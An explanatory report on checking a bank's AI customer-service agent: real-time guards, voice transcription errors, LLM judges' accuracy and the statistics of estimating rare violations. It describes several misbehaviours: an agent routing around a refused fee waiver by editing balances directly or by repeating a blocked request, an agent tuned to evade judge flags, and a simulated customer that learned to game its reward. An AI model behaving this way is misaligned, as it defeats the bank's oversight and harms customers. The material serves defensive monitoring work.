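Checking a reply sentence by sentence can hide much of the delay. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a small model that checks each sentence while the agent writes the next, and shows the customer only sentences that have passed. The delay it adds to the whole reply is

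(M − 1) × max(0, D − s) + D

where M is the number of sentences, D is the time per check and s is the time the agent takes to write a sentence. If each check finishes before the next sentence does, only the last one adds any delay. In the SentGuard tests, a typical reply had 16 short sentences and a check took 36 milliseconds. If the agent writes a sentence in 0.2 seconds, the whole reply arrives just 36 milliseconds late.

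These fast models mostly look for harmful content. Comparing a promise with the bank's reporting rules requires a larger model and a document search. If that took one second per sentence, the formula would give a delay of 13 seconds. Checking the finished draft once would add about one second, but the customer would see nothing until the check was finished. That wait is reasonable for a chat about late fees.

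### Voice

On the phone, a second of silence is much more noticeable. People in conversation usually leave less than 0.2 seconds between turns, but the three voice systems that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested took a median of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds to give a real answer. A tool call added about another second. The bank's checks would lengthen a wait that is already too long.

How much the bank can check during a call depends on how the system produces speech. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes a chained design in which one model turns the caller's speech into text, the agent writes a reply, and another model reads it aloud. With this design, the bank can finish all its text checks before the caller hears the reply. Other designs use a model that listens and speaks directly, which makes conversation more natural but leaves no finished draft to approve.

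With those models, the check runs alongside the speech. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes software that checks the transcript of the agent's reply every 100 characters by default and cuts off the audio if it finds a problem. The system writes text faster than it speaks, so the check often stops the words before the caller hears them. When it doesn't, the borrower may hear "Nothing about this will reach the credit—" and then silence. She could easily fill in the rest, so the agent has to correct the statement aloud.

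Screening the caller's words has a similar problem, because the transcript of what she said can arrive after the agent has started to answer. The bank can make the agent wait for the screen, but the caller then hears a longer silence.

The transcript may also be wrong. In the freight tests, the two chained systems got 5% to 6% of words wrong but about 13% of amounts, compared with 3% of amounts for a direct speech model. If the caller says $1,500 and the system transcribes $500, even a payment check that works perfectly will check the wrong amount. The agent should read the amount back to the caller before acting on it.

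Consent is just as easy to mishear, because people say "ok" on the phone to show that they are listening. When a recorded carrier did this while the agent was talking, the chained systems registered an agreement in 5 of 30 calls. The recordings were all of one speaker, so the rate could differ a lot elsewhere. Still, a bank shouldn't treat an "ok" in the middle of an explanation as acceptance of a repayment plan. Its agent should finish the explanation, ask a direct question and wait for the answer. If a caller interrupts a required disclosure, the agent also has to return to it, because the caller may have heard only part of it.

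Identity checks can shut out honest callers. Ray and colleagues found that misheard names could make authentication fail. When callers had varied accents, one company's voice agent lost 38% of its performance, while the performance of another company's agent barely changed. A bank should compare how often callers with different accents fail the check, and offer them a way to confirm their identity in its app.

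### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

A check is only useful if the agent can't get around it. If the agent's login lets it change account balances directly, it can credit $35 without ever calling the waiver tool. The bank should therefore let the agent access fees only through that tool, and should not let it edit the rules, the fee history or the settings of the checks. Even without bad intentions, an agent may treat a refused waiver as an obstacle and look for another way to get the customer what they want.

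The checks also need facts from outside the agent. In the system by Yu's team, the rules use facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's statements. This is still too permissive for a waiver limit, because a customer could misreport her past waivers. Kang and colleagues use the customer's messages as evidence only of her choices and consent, and tool results as evidence of everything else.

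The researchers' own system leaves a gap. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message and returns advice on what to do instead, but then the block switches off until the customer writes again. An agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the request will succeed. The researchers describe the block as advisory, which is fine for an experiment, but a bank's waiver tool should refuse every unauthorised request, including repeats.

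A tool in a web chat may run in the customer's browser, where a skilled customer could alter it. OpenAI advises developers to run sensitive actions on the server, and its example sends refund requests there for a decision.

Keeping some information from the agent also helps. The freight agent is never given the highest price it may pay. It proposes an amount to a tool that returns only "accepted" or "rejected", so a carrier can't talk the agent into revealing the limit.

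### When the customer sends an AI agent

Suppose the borrower tells her own AI agent to get the fee refunded instead of writing to the bank herself. Mills reports that one in five UK adults are already open to AI making financial decisions for them, and he recommends that the FCA lay the foundations for this kind of delegation.

The usual identity check then proves much less, because a thief's agent can supply the borrower's date of birth and card digits just as her own agent can. Correct answers also don't show what she has allowed the agent to do. FINRA lists agents that exceed their user's actual or intended authority among the risks for brokers, and a customer's agent could do the same. It would be safer for the borrower to log in to the bank herself and grant her agent a limited permission, for example to read her account and dispute fees for 30 days, but not to move money. Open banking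 in the UK already works much this way for apps that read accounts. The bank's tools can then check the permission in code, and the borrower can withdraw it at any time.

Consent also becomes harder to establish. If the bank's agent proposes a repayment plan and the borrower's agent accepts it, the borrower may not know that the plan exists. For anything costly or hard to reverse, the bank should ask her to approve it in the bank's own app. This removes some of the convenience she wanted from her agent, so it makes little sense for a $35 refund.

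Disclosures may never reach the borrower. Her agent could receive the notice about credit reporting and summarise the conversation as "fee dispute rejected", so the bank should send important notices to her directly as well as to her agent. The bank may also lose the signs it relies on for escalation, because an agent told to recover $35 has little reason to mention that she lost her job. The bank's agent should ask about hardship, and code should still look for missed payments.

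A customer's AI agent can also keep repeating a request. If the bank's agent wrongly agrees in one conversation out of fifty, a customer's agent that tries fifty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on repeated requests would help, but a rule in the waiver tool would work however many times the agent asked.

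## How accurately can software review finished conversations?

Checks made during a conversation have to be quick, so they miss some violations. After the conversation ends, a bank can run a slower review of the whole exchange, the trace and the account records together. People do this well but slowly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) report that their human reviewers needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation. At that pace, reviewing 20,000 late-fee conversations a month would take 50 to 75 full-time reviewers, whereas software can review them overnight.

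### From recording to result

An automated review starts with text. Chats are already text, but for a phone call, software first has to transcribe the audio, work out who is speaking and note the time of each turn.

The software then redacts the text by replacing card numbers, birth dates and other private details with labels. This limits how many people and vendors see the details, but it can also destroy evidence. If a label replaces every date, nobody can tell whether the last waiver was seven or seventeen months ago. The bank should run the checks that need the private values before redacting the text, and then pass on only the results, such as "identity check passed".

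Next, the software selects the rules that apply. The late-fee agent might have 40 rules, five of which apply to the borrower's conversation. Code can select some of them from the trace, since the waiver limit applies whenever the agent calls the waiver tool. A language model has to match "that's unfair" to the complaints rule. If it misses the match, no later step will find the missing complaint record.

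The software now judges each of the agent's turns against the selected rules. A turn is one message to the customer, plus any tool calls that led to it. The false promise about the credit bureau occurs in a single turn, so the software can judge it there. It can judge omissions, such as the missing hardship offer, only after the conversation ends, because until then the agent could still make the offer in its next message.

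For each violation, the judge should name the rule and quote the words that broke it. Code can confirm that the quoted words appear in the transcript, which catches invented quotes. A person can then check the verdict in seconds without reading the whole conversation.

Finally, code combines the verdicts into a result for the conversation and routes it for follow-up. One serious violation should fail the whole conversation, because an average would hide it. The false promise should go to someone who can correct it the same day, the second waiver to the engineers, and any low-confidence verdict to a human reviewer.

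### Making a scorecard item checkable

A call-centre scorecard might include the question "Did the agent respond appropriately to the customer's circumstances?" An experienced evaluator knows that an appropriate response includes hardship help, but an LLM judge could easily pass the late-fee agent because it apologised warmly and waived the fee. The bank can rewrite the question like this.

| Part of the item | Checkable version |
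|---|---|
| When it applies | The customer mentions losing work or income, illness or trouble paying, or the account shows three missed payments |
| What the agent must do | Say that the bank can lower or pause payments, and offer to arrange it, before the conversation ends |
| What counts | Any wording that makes both points |
| What doesn't count | An apology, a fee waiver or a link to the general help page |
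| Evidence | The customer's words or the payment record, and the agent's offer |
| Possible results | Met, not met, doesn't apply, can't tell |

The judge can answer "can't tell" because a judge that has to answer yes or no will guess. "Was the agent accurate?" also needs to be replaced with a question the judge can check, such as "Does every statement about credit records agree with the bank's reporting rules?" The judge needs the text of those rules to answer it.

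### Phrase lists, classifiers and language models

The oldest method is to search for phrases. It works well for a disclosure with fixed wording, and anyone can see why it flagged a conversation. But a search for "won't affect your credit" will miss "nothing about this will reach the credit bureau".

A trained classifier learns from conversations that people have marked. It can recognise new wording, costs little to run and gives a probability, so the bank can choose how cautious to be. But it needs many marked examples, and the bank has to retrain it when the rule changes. A general LLM judge needs no examples because the bank gives it the rule in plain language, and the bank can change the rule by editing a sentence. A fine-tuned judge is a language model with extra training on marked conversations. It takes more work to build but, so far, is often more accurate for its size.

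Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, compared several of these methods on 1,020 questions and answers about finance, which three experts had marked against Chinese regulations. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are true violations) with sensitivity (the share of true violations that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

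GPT-5.1 scored 64 out of 100 on the answers. A small model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 23 before training on financial rules and 85 after. Classifiers built to detect general harms such as toxic language mostly scored below 50. One scored 19 or 73, depending on how the researchers treated answers it had labelled "controversial". A bank that buys such a classifier therefore needs to test its settings as well as the product.

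The trained model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same process as the test. The test contains single questions and answers about matters like money laundering, which are very different from a chat about a late fee. The researchers, who work for Alibaba, also tested the model on policies from sources it had not seen. It caught 52 of 100 prohibited requests at first and 88 after training on examples it had generated from those policies. That is encouraging for a bank with its own rulebook, but all 100 requests were prohibited, so the test did not measure false alarms.

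*ReguSim* (2026) describes a similar gap in a simulation of financial surveillance, where the best language models performed worse than a detector trained on labelled examples and given the same evidence.

### A test with planted violations

*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, April 2026) tested LLM judges on a task much closer to a bank's. The benchmark has 318 synthetic customer-service conversations, averaging 16.6 turns each: 85 with an airline, 111 in healthcare and 122 in insurance.

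The researchers started with real companies' rules and had a language model write more. For each conversation, they altered 30% of the steps for handling the customer's request and, half the time, one other rule, then gave the altered rulebook to a simulated agent. A simulated customer steered the conversation towards the altered rules. Because the agent obeyed the altered rulebook, the researchers knew which turns broke the original one. Each conversation contained 3.7 violations on average.

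Each judge received the conversation and the original rulebook. For every turn, it had to say which rule applied and whether the agent had broken it. The researchers used three measures:

- Strict guideline accuracy is the share of compliant turns for which the judge both named the right rule and found no violation.
- Violation detection accuracy is the share of violating turns that the judge flagged, even if it named the wrong rule.
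- Conversation-level accuracy is the share of conversations in which the judge got the rule and the verdict right on every turn.

The ranges below run from each judge's worst sector to its best.

| Judge | Compliant turns right | Violating turns caught | Conversations wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
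| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column makes the judges look less accurate than they are. A judge with an independent 95% chance of getting each turn right would get every turn right in only 42% of 17-turn conversations. The measure also counts a correct verdict as an error if the judge names the wrong rule. The middle column is more useful to a bank that mainly wants to find violations. It shows that Gemini 3 Pro missed 5% to 9% of violating turns and GPT-5 missed 16% to 22%.

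False alarms add up over a conversation in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged 3% of compliant turns would flag 40% of 17-turn conversations in which the agent did nothing wrong.

The fine-tuned judge is the most useful result for a firm with a limited budget. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 airline examples, using explanations that GPT-5 wrote after being given the correct answers. The judge then caught more violations than GPT-5 in all three sectors, including the two it had not trained on. It mostly did worse than Gemini 3 Pro, beating it on whole conversations only in the airline sector. A firm can run a model of this size on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send customers' conversations to another company.

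The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers kept only violations that another LLM judge had failed to detect. Cruder violations, such as a flat refusal to take a complaint, should be easier to catch. But that other judge agreed with a human expert on only 84 of 100 sampled cases, and it may sometimes have been right to see no violation. In those cases, the benchmark penalises judges for a correct verdict. There can't be many of them, since Gemini 3 Pro flagged more than 90% of the planted violations.

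Real conversations also contain far fewer violations than 3.7 each, so a bank can't use these scores to estimate what share of its own flags would be correct. Several of the researchers worked at Cresta, which sells contact-centre software, though it is hard to see how low scores for LLM judges would help the company. The models are also dated, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. GPT-4o caught just over half of the violations, while Gemini 3 Pro, released about a year and a half later, caught more than nine in ten.

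### How judges go wrong

Yang and colleagues read 464 of GPT-5's errors to find their causes. The most common was matching a turn to the wrong rule. This accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns, and some of those were harmless. In one example, the agent said a polite goodbye after transferring a customer, and GPT-5 correctly found no violation but matched the turn to the rule on transfers. On violating turns, the same mistake accounted for 70% of the errors and caused GPT-5 to miss violations, because the agent's wrong behaviour looked like a different step in the procedure and GPT-5 checked it against that step instead.

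In the remaining errors, GPT-5 was either too strict with compliant turns or too lenient with violations. An insurance customer asked for a document covering "this year's policy term", and the agent repeated the phrase back to confirm it. GPT-5 marked this as a violation because the agent hadn't given calendar dates, which the customer had never mentioned. When an airline passenger reported a damaged wheelchair, the rule required the agent to transfer the passenger to a human or a claims workflow. The agent started taking the claim itself, and GPT-5 accepted this as equivalent.

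In the late-fee conversation, an overly strict judge might fail an agent that offered to "reduce your instalments" because the agent didn't use the policy's term, "hardship help". An overly lenient judge might accept the $35 waiver as hardship help. The "what counts" and "what doesn't count" rows in the rewritten scorecard item are meant to prevent these mistakes.

A judge can also be far too strict overall. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts on a simulated flight-booking agent with those of two human annotators. The annotators agreed on 207 of 208 cases, in which they found 42 violations. The judge caught 38 of those but also raised 121 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its flags were correct.

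When the researchers gave this judge the same conversation twice, it returned the same verdict more than 90% of the time, which would have been enough to pass a common test of reliability. But a judge can repeat the same mistake, so a bank that measures only consistency will learn little about accuracy.

One rule required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. None of the judge's flags for that rule was correct. When the researchers replaced the judge with code that looked for unconfirmed changes in the trace, the code found none, because the agent hardly ever changed anything. The two annotators had also co-written the paper, and the rules were rather fussy (one required the agent to mention premium fares). Still, a bank should also use code for anything it can determine from the trace.

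### Choosing a different judge changes the result

More recent LLM judges still disagree with one another. In the Dialpad tests of October 2026, where five judges gave the same agent very different pass rates, Laskar and colleagues also compared verdicts conversation by conversation and found that two judges agreed 84.2% of the time on average.

That figure makes the judges look better than they are, because most of the agents failed most of the scenarios, and two judges that fail nearly everything will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate.

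The judges differed mainly in how strict they were. Of the five, Gemma 4 gave the highest pass rate, or tied for it, for 16 of the 17 agents, and GPT-5.5 gave the lowest, or tied for it, for 16. All five still ranked the same agent first. A bank can therefore be more confident in a judge's comparison of two versions of its agent than in the pass rate the judge gives. If the bank replaces the judge, it should have the old and new judges mark the same conversations for a while. Otherwise, it may think the agent has improved when the new judge is just more lenient.

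Agreement also doesn't show that either judge is right. The two judges that agreed most often, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

### Voice agents

Singh and colleagues compared the scores that humans gave 242 voice-agent conversations with scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Roughly half the conversations were with a phone company and half with a shop. The table shows the average scores given by one human annotator and by GPT-5. Higher scores are better except in rows marked with an asterisk.

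| Criterion | Phone company: human | Phone company: GPT-5 | Shop: human | Shop: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key details captured correctly | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Confirmations requested that were necessary | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Necessary confirmations that the agent requested | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Irreversible actions confirmed first | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Confirmation requested when safety required it | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
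| Goal reached despite a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Customer had to repeat or correct something* | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Errors the agent recovered from | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error* | 1.67 | 0.93 | 2.51 | 2.02 |

The human annotator's scores were close to GPT-5's on efficiency and on whether the agent had requested the necessary confirmations. They differed most on safety. In the phone company's conversations, the annotator found that the agent had confirmed nearly every irreversible action before taking it, while GPT-5 put the share at about a fifth. The two other human annotators also gave high scores on this measure. GPT-4.1's scores were similar to GPT-5's on most criteria, but were much higher on unnecessary confirmations in the shop's conversations.

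The researchers' definitions suggest that humans were more lenient about safety than the models, although the researchers conclude the opposite. A higher score means that the agent confirmed more actions, and the humans gave higher scores. GPT-5 also scored the agent 1.00 for necessary confirmations in general and 0.20 for confirmations for safety, even though the two criteria have almost the same definition. Either the models were badly wrong or the instructions were unclear. The researchers suspect that unclear wording affected the scores for escalations. When the agent passed a locked-phone case to a human, the models sometimes credited it for caution and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the task.

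The three human annotators also disagreed on some criteria. In one set of phone-company conversations, their average counts of recovery turns were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. Because the study compares averages, even the close results might hide disagreement about individual conversations. The researchers work for Sprinklr, a customer-service software company. Neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5 is a current model, so the study is better evidence that a judge needs checking on each criterion separately than of how today's judges would score.

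### When the transcript is wrong

Software that reviews phone calls usually works from a transcript, and transcription errors tend to fall on the words that matter most. In the voice-agent conversations, the software often got customer names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses wrong. Some callers gave their phone number in the format the agent had requested and still had to repeat it. Amounts were also a weak point in the freight-negotiation tests.

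If the agent and the judge use the same transcript, an error in it can mislead both. Suppose a borrower offers to pay $50, the transcription software records $15, and the agent sets up a plan for $15. It will look to the judge as if the agent did just what the customer asked. After the call, a bank can transcribe the recording again with a different system, which doesn't have to work in real time, and have a person listen wherever the two versions differ on an amount, date or name.

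Unequal accuracy across accents would make this worse. Ray and colleagues found that some voice agents handle accents much worse than others. If the transcription software behind the review has the same weakness, the review will miss more violations in calls with the customers the agent already serves worst. Suppose the agent commits 100 violations against each of two groups, and the review catches 90 in one group but only 70 in the other because the transcripts are poorer. The second group would appear to be treated better. Before comparing groups, the bank needs people to listen to a sample of recordings from each.

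### What the judge should see

Details that have nothing to do with the rules can change a language model's verdict on a call. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues gave 18 models 3,000 real call transcripts, then changed details such as the employee's name, dialect or job title without changing the substance of the call. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped. Changing a name to suggest a different ethnicity flipped 6.0% on average, and adding a few words of dialect or another language raised this to 9.7%. Information about the employee's past performance flipped the most, up to 16.4%. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

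Some of these flips may be random. An AI agent also has no ethnicity that could bias a judge, but its customers do, so the bank can run the same experiment by changing a borrower's name or dialect and checking whether the verdict on the agent changes. It can also withhold the agent's past scores from the judge.

The agent's own explanations deserve the same caution. *ReguSim* had the language model Claude Fable check orders from a simulated trader. When the model was also given the trader's reasons for an order, it became more likely to accept orders that broke the rules. Explicitly instructing it to check the rules reduced the error. A note in the late-fee agent's trace, such as "waiver granted because customer qualifies", could mislead a judge in the same way. The judge needs the fee history, which shows that the customer doesn't qualify.

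### When the judge has the agent's blind spots

The agent may make its false promise because its model wrongly treats a late payment as on time once the fee is waived. A judge that runs on the same model may repeat the error and approve the promise. Something similar happened with the 14-day withdrawal rule in Huyut's simulated bank.

Choosing a different model helps less than one might expect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike language models are with a formula much like Cohen's kappa:

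similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, whether right or wrong. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so. Correcting for expected agreement matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will still agree on at least 81% of questions.

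The researchers then had nine models judge 39 others' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This is partly because good models resemble each other, but similarity and score were still correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

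In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a problem for firms that want to use a panel of models as judges. Two judges that each miss 10% of violations will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

Exam questions are very different from customer conversations, and a bank can give its judge the right answer, which these judges didn't have. A judge given the bank's reporting rules doesn't need to rely on its training for facts about credit records. It can still misread the rules in the same way as the agent, as Huyut's result suggests, so the bank shouldn't rely on this check alone.

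Code doesn't share a language model's mistakes, so it remains the best check on dates, amounts, limits and the order of steps. For the other rules, the bank should choose a judge model from a different developer than the agent's and then test whether the choice helped. It can run the judge on violations by its own agent that people have confirmed, and on similar violations by employees. If the judge catches 90% of the employees' violations but only 70% of the agent's, it probably makes some of the same mistakes as the agent.

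Training a judge on marked examples may also help. The fine-tuned judge in CompliBench caught more violations than GPT-5, even though it learned from GPT-5's explanations and could have inherited its weaknesses. Its training examples came with correct answers from outside the model. A bank that trains its own judge also needs such answers, confirmed by people or code.

The people in charge of the judge should also be independent. If the team that builds the agent can edit the judge's instructions, it can raise the agent's score, perhaps unintentionally, by making the judge more lenient. Compliance should control those instructions and approve every change. A vendor that supplies both the agent and the judge has an interest in high scores, and the bank should at least ask which model each one uses.

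Engineers should also avoid tuning the agent until the judge stops flagging it, because the agent may learn to avoid flags without behaving any better. Mishra and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a simulated customer to provoke violations, using the judge's flags as part of its reward. During training, the flags for unconfirmed booking changes rose from 133 to 302. Code checks confirmed none of them, which showed that the simulated customer had learned to trigger false alarms.

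### What "100% coverage" means

Vendors of automated review software often advertise that it covers every conversation, while human reviewers see only a small share. This wider coverage makes even an imperfect judge far better than a small sample for finding the borrowers who need a correction. If 400 of the bank's 20,000 late-fee borrowers hear the false promise each month, people who read 5% of the conversations will find about 20 of them. A judge that catches 80%, roughly GPT-5's rate in CompliBench, would find 320.

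But coverage doesn't measure accuracy, since software that reviewed every conversation and flagged none would also have 100% coverage. The judge in this example misses 80 borrowers a month, and if its errors are systematic, it may miss the same kind of borrower every month. The bank also can't determine the number of violations from the number of flags alone, because some flags are false and some violations aren't flagged.

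Software that reviews every conversation may still check it against only five of 40 rules. It may also read only transcripts, and so miss unlogged complaints, second waivers and customers who never got through. Before relying on the software, a bank should ask the vendor to test it on a set of the bank's own conversations that people have marked, and to report the share of violations it catches and the number of false alarms it raises for each serious rule.

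## How many violations are there, and how many are missed?

Suppose a large bank's AI agent has a million conversations a month and commits a serious violation in 0.2% of them, or 2,000. An LLM judge reviews every conversation. It flags 80% of those with violations (its sensitivity), roughly GPT-5's rate in CompliBench, and correctly leaves 98% of compliant conversations unflagged (its specificity). The bank sees only the flags and doesn't know any of these percentages.

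The judge flags 1,600 of the violations and misses 400. It also flags 2% of the 998,000 compliant conversations, which adds 19,960 false alarms. Only 1,600 of the bank's 21,560 flags are therefore correct, a precision of 7.4%. A manager who treated every flag as a violation would report a violation rate of 2.2%, almost eleven times the true rate.

Precision is this low because violations are rare, not because the judge is unusually bad. The same judge would have much higher precision if the agent broke the rules more often.

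| True violation rate | Flags | True violations flagged | Precision | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 176,000 | 160,000 | 91% | 40,000 |
| 2% | 35,600 | 16,000 | 45% | 4,000 |
| 0.2% | 21,560 | 1,600 | 7.4% | 400 |
| 0.02% | 20,156 | 160 | 0.8% | 40 |

If the agent's violation rate fell from 0.2% to 0.02%, the number of flags would fall by less than 7%. A drop that small could just as easily come from a slight change in how strict the judge is. So the bank can't determine how many violations there are by reviewing every conversation.

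The flags are still a good place to look for violations. A reviewer will find a violation in about one of every 13 or 14 flagged conversations, compared with one in 500 conversations picked at random. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied monitors for agents that use tools and similarly concluded that when failures are rare, a monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace that review.

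A second judge can also filter the flags. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true violations, 2,518 flags would remain, and 60% of them would be true violations. The bank would miss another 80 violations. The filter would work much less well if both judges made the same mistakes.

### Working back from the flags

Doctors have the same problem when they screen a population for a rare disease with an imperfect test. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive step by step. Flags come from two sources, true violations and false alarms. If π is the true violation rate, then

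flag rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving this for π gives

π = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The bank's flag rate is 0.02156, so the formula gives (0.02156 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00156 / 0.78 = 0.002, which is the true rate of 0.2%.

This estimate is correct only because the bank used exactly the right specificity for the judge. If it had assumed 98.1%, its estimate would have been 0.33%. At 97.9% it would have been 0.07%, and at 97.8% it would have been negative. Most flags are false alarms, so the formula subtracts one number from another that is only slightly larger, and a small error in either changes the result a lot. Errors in sensitivity matter far less here. If the bank had assumed 75% instead of 80%, its estimate would still have been 0.21%.

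The bank would need people to label about 75,000 compliant conversations to estimate the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points. Even then, its estimate of the violation rate could be off by 0.13 percentage points in either direction.

Edwards and colleagues show how uncertain the corrected figure can be. A rapid test found HIV in 5.3% of 225 pregnant people in East Africa. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could have been close to zero or well above 5%. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

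AI companies also have trouble measuring rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates how often users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking. The company warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

### What a random sample adds

The bank could ignore the judge and have people read a random sample of 20,000 conversations (2%). They would find about 40 violations, for an estimated violation rate of 0.2% with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14% to 0.26%.

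The sample also gives an estimate of how many violations the judge misses. Of the 40 violations, the judge would have flagged about 32 and missed eight. Eight misses in 20,000 is equivalent to 400 in a million, but with so few misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 790.

These figures assume that the reviewers are right. If they wrongly marked just one compliant conversation in a thousand as a violation, they would add 20 false cases to the 40 real ones. The bank should have a second person check every conversation they mark as a violation, which takes little work when there are only about 60.

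It seems wasteful to throw away a million verdicts from the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine them with the human sample. The bank starts with the judge's flag rate for all conversations, then uses the sample to measure how far off the judge is:

estimated rate = flag rate overall + (human violation rate in sample − flag rate in sample)

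In the bank's sample, the judge flags about 431 conversations (2.156%) and people find 40 violations (0.2%). The correction is therefore −1.956 percentage points, and the estimate is 2.156% − 1.956% = 0.2%. The method requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy. If the sample is random and large enough, a bad judge widens the interval without making it misleading.

For this bank, the interval would be more than three times as wide as the one from the human sample alone, because using the judge adds more noise than information. The sample contains about 399 false alarms, and chance typically moves that number by about 20 in either direction. It typically moves the number of real violations by only about six.

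*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight that depends on how informative they are. Here the best weight is only about 0.07, so the method almost ignores the judge. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a rule of thumb for the benefit: the share of human labels saved is roughly R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For two yes-or-no verdicts,

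R² = π(1 − π)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [flag rate × (1 − flag rate)]

This comes to about 6% for the bank, which would save roughly 1,150 of its 20,000 labels. If one conversation in five contained a violation, the same judge would save about two-thirds of the labels. The judge can save a lot of work on common faults, such as a clumsy explanation of a fee, but very little on the rare faults that worry a regulator most.

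### Which correction to use

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's measured error rates. They simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. The usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while their interval, using 200 human labels, contained it about 95% of the time.

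They also asked when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than using the same human labels as a plain random sample. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, but on an easier benchmark even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was. By their formula, the judge in the bank example falls far short of the threshold. With 20,000 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would have about 16 times the variance of the human sample alone, compared with ten times for the basic version of prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in general, at least in large samples.

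Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the violation rate differs between the human-marked conversations and the ones the bank wants to know about, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. This helps a bank that marks one set of conversations and reuses it for a year. But Rogan-Gladen only works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and when violations are rare, even a tiny change in specificity makes the estimate badly wrong. A bank that draws a fresh random sample every month avoids the problem.

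Reusing old error rates is also risky when the bank compares two agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. PPI++, using separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points rather than 4.8.

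These were small models and the judge was poor, so the reversal is an extreme case. Still, a new version of the bank's agent may word its answers differently, and a judge that worked well on the old version may work badly on the new one. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when these differ between models.

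### Reading the conversations nobody flagged

Many compliance teams would spend their time on the flagged conversations. At this bank, a team that read all 21,560 would find 1,600 violations but miss the other 400, and might report a rate of 0.16%. If an update then halved the judge's sensitivity, the team would find only 800 violations the next month and would probably conclude that the agent had improved.

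The bank therefore has to read some unflagged conversations as well. It can do this with far fewer than 20,000 labels by using *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the conversations into groups, sampling each one separately, and weighting the results by the size of each group:

estimated rate = (share flagged × violation rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × violation rate among unflagged)

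In the example, this is 2.156% × 7.4% plus 97.844% × 0.041%, or 0.16% + 0.04%.

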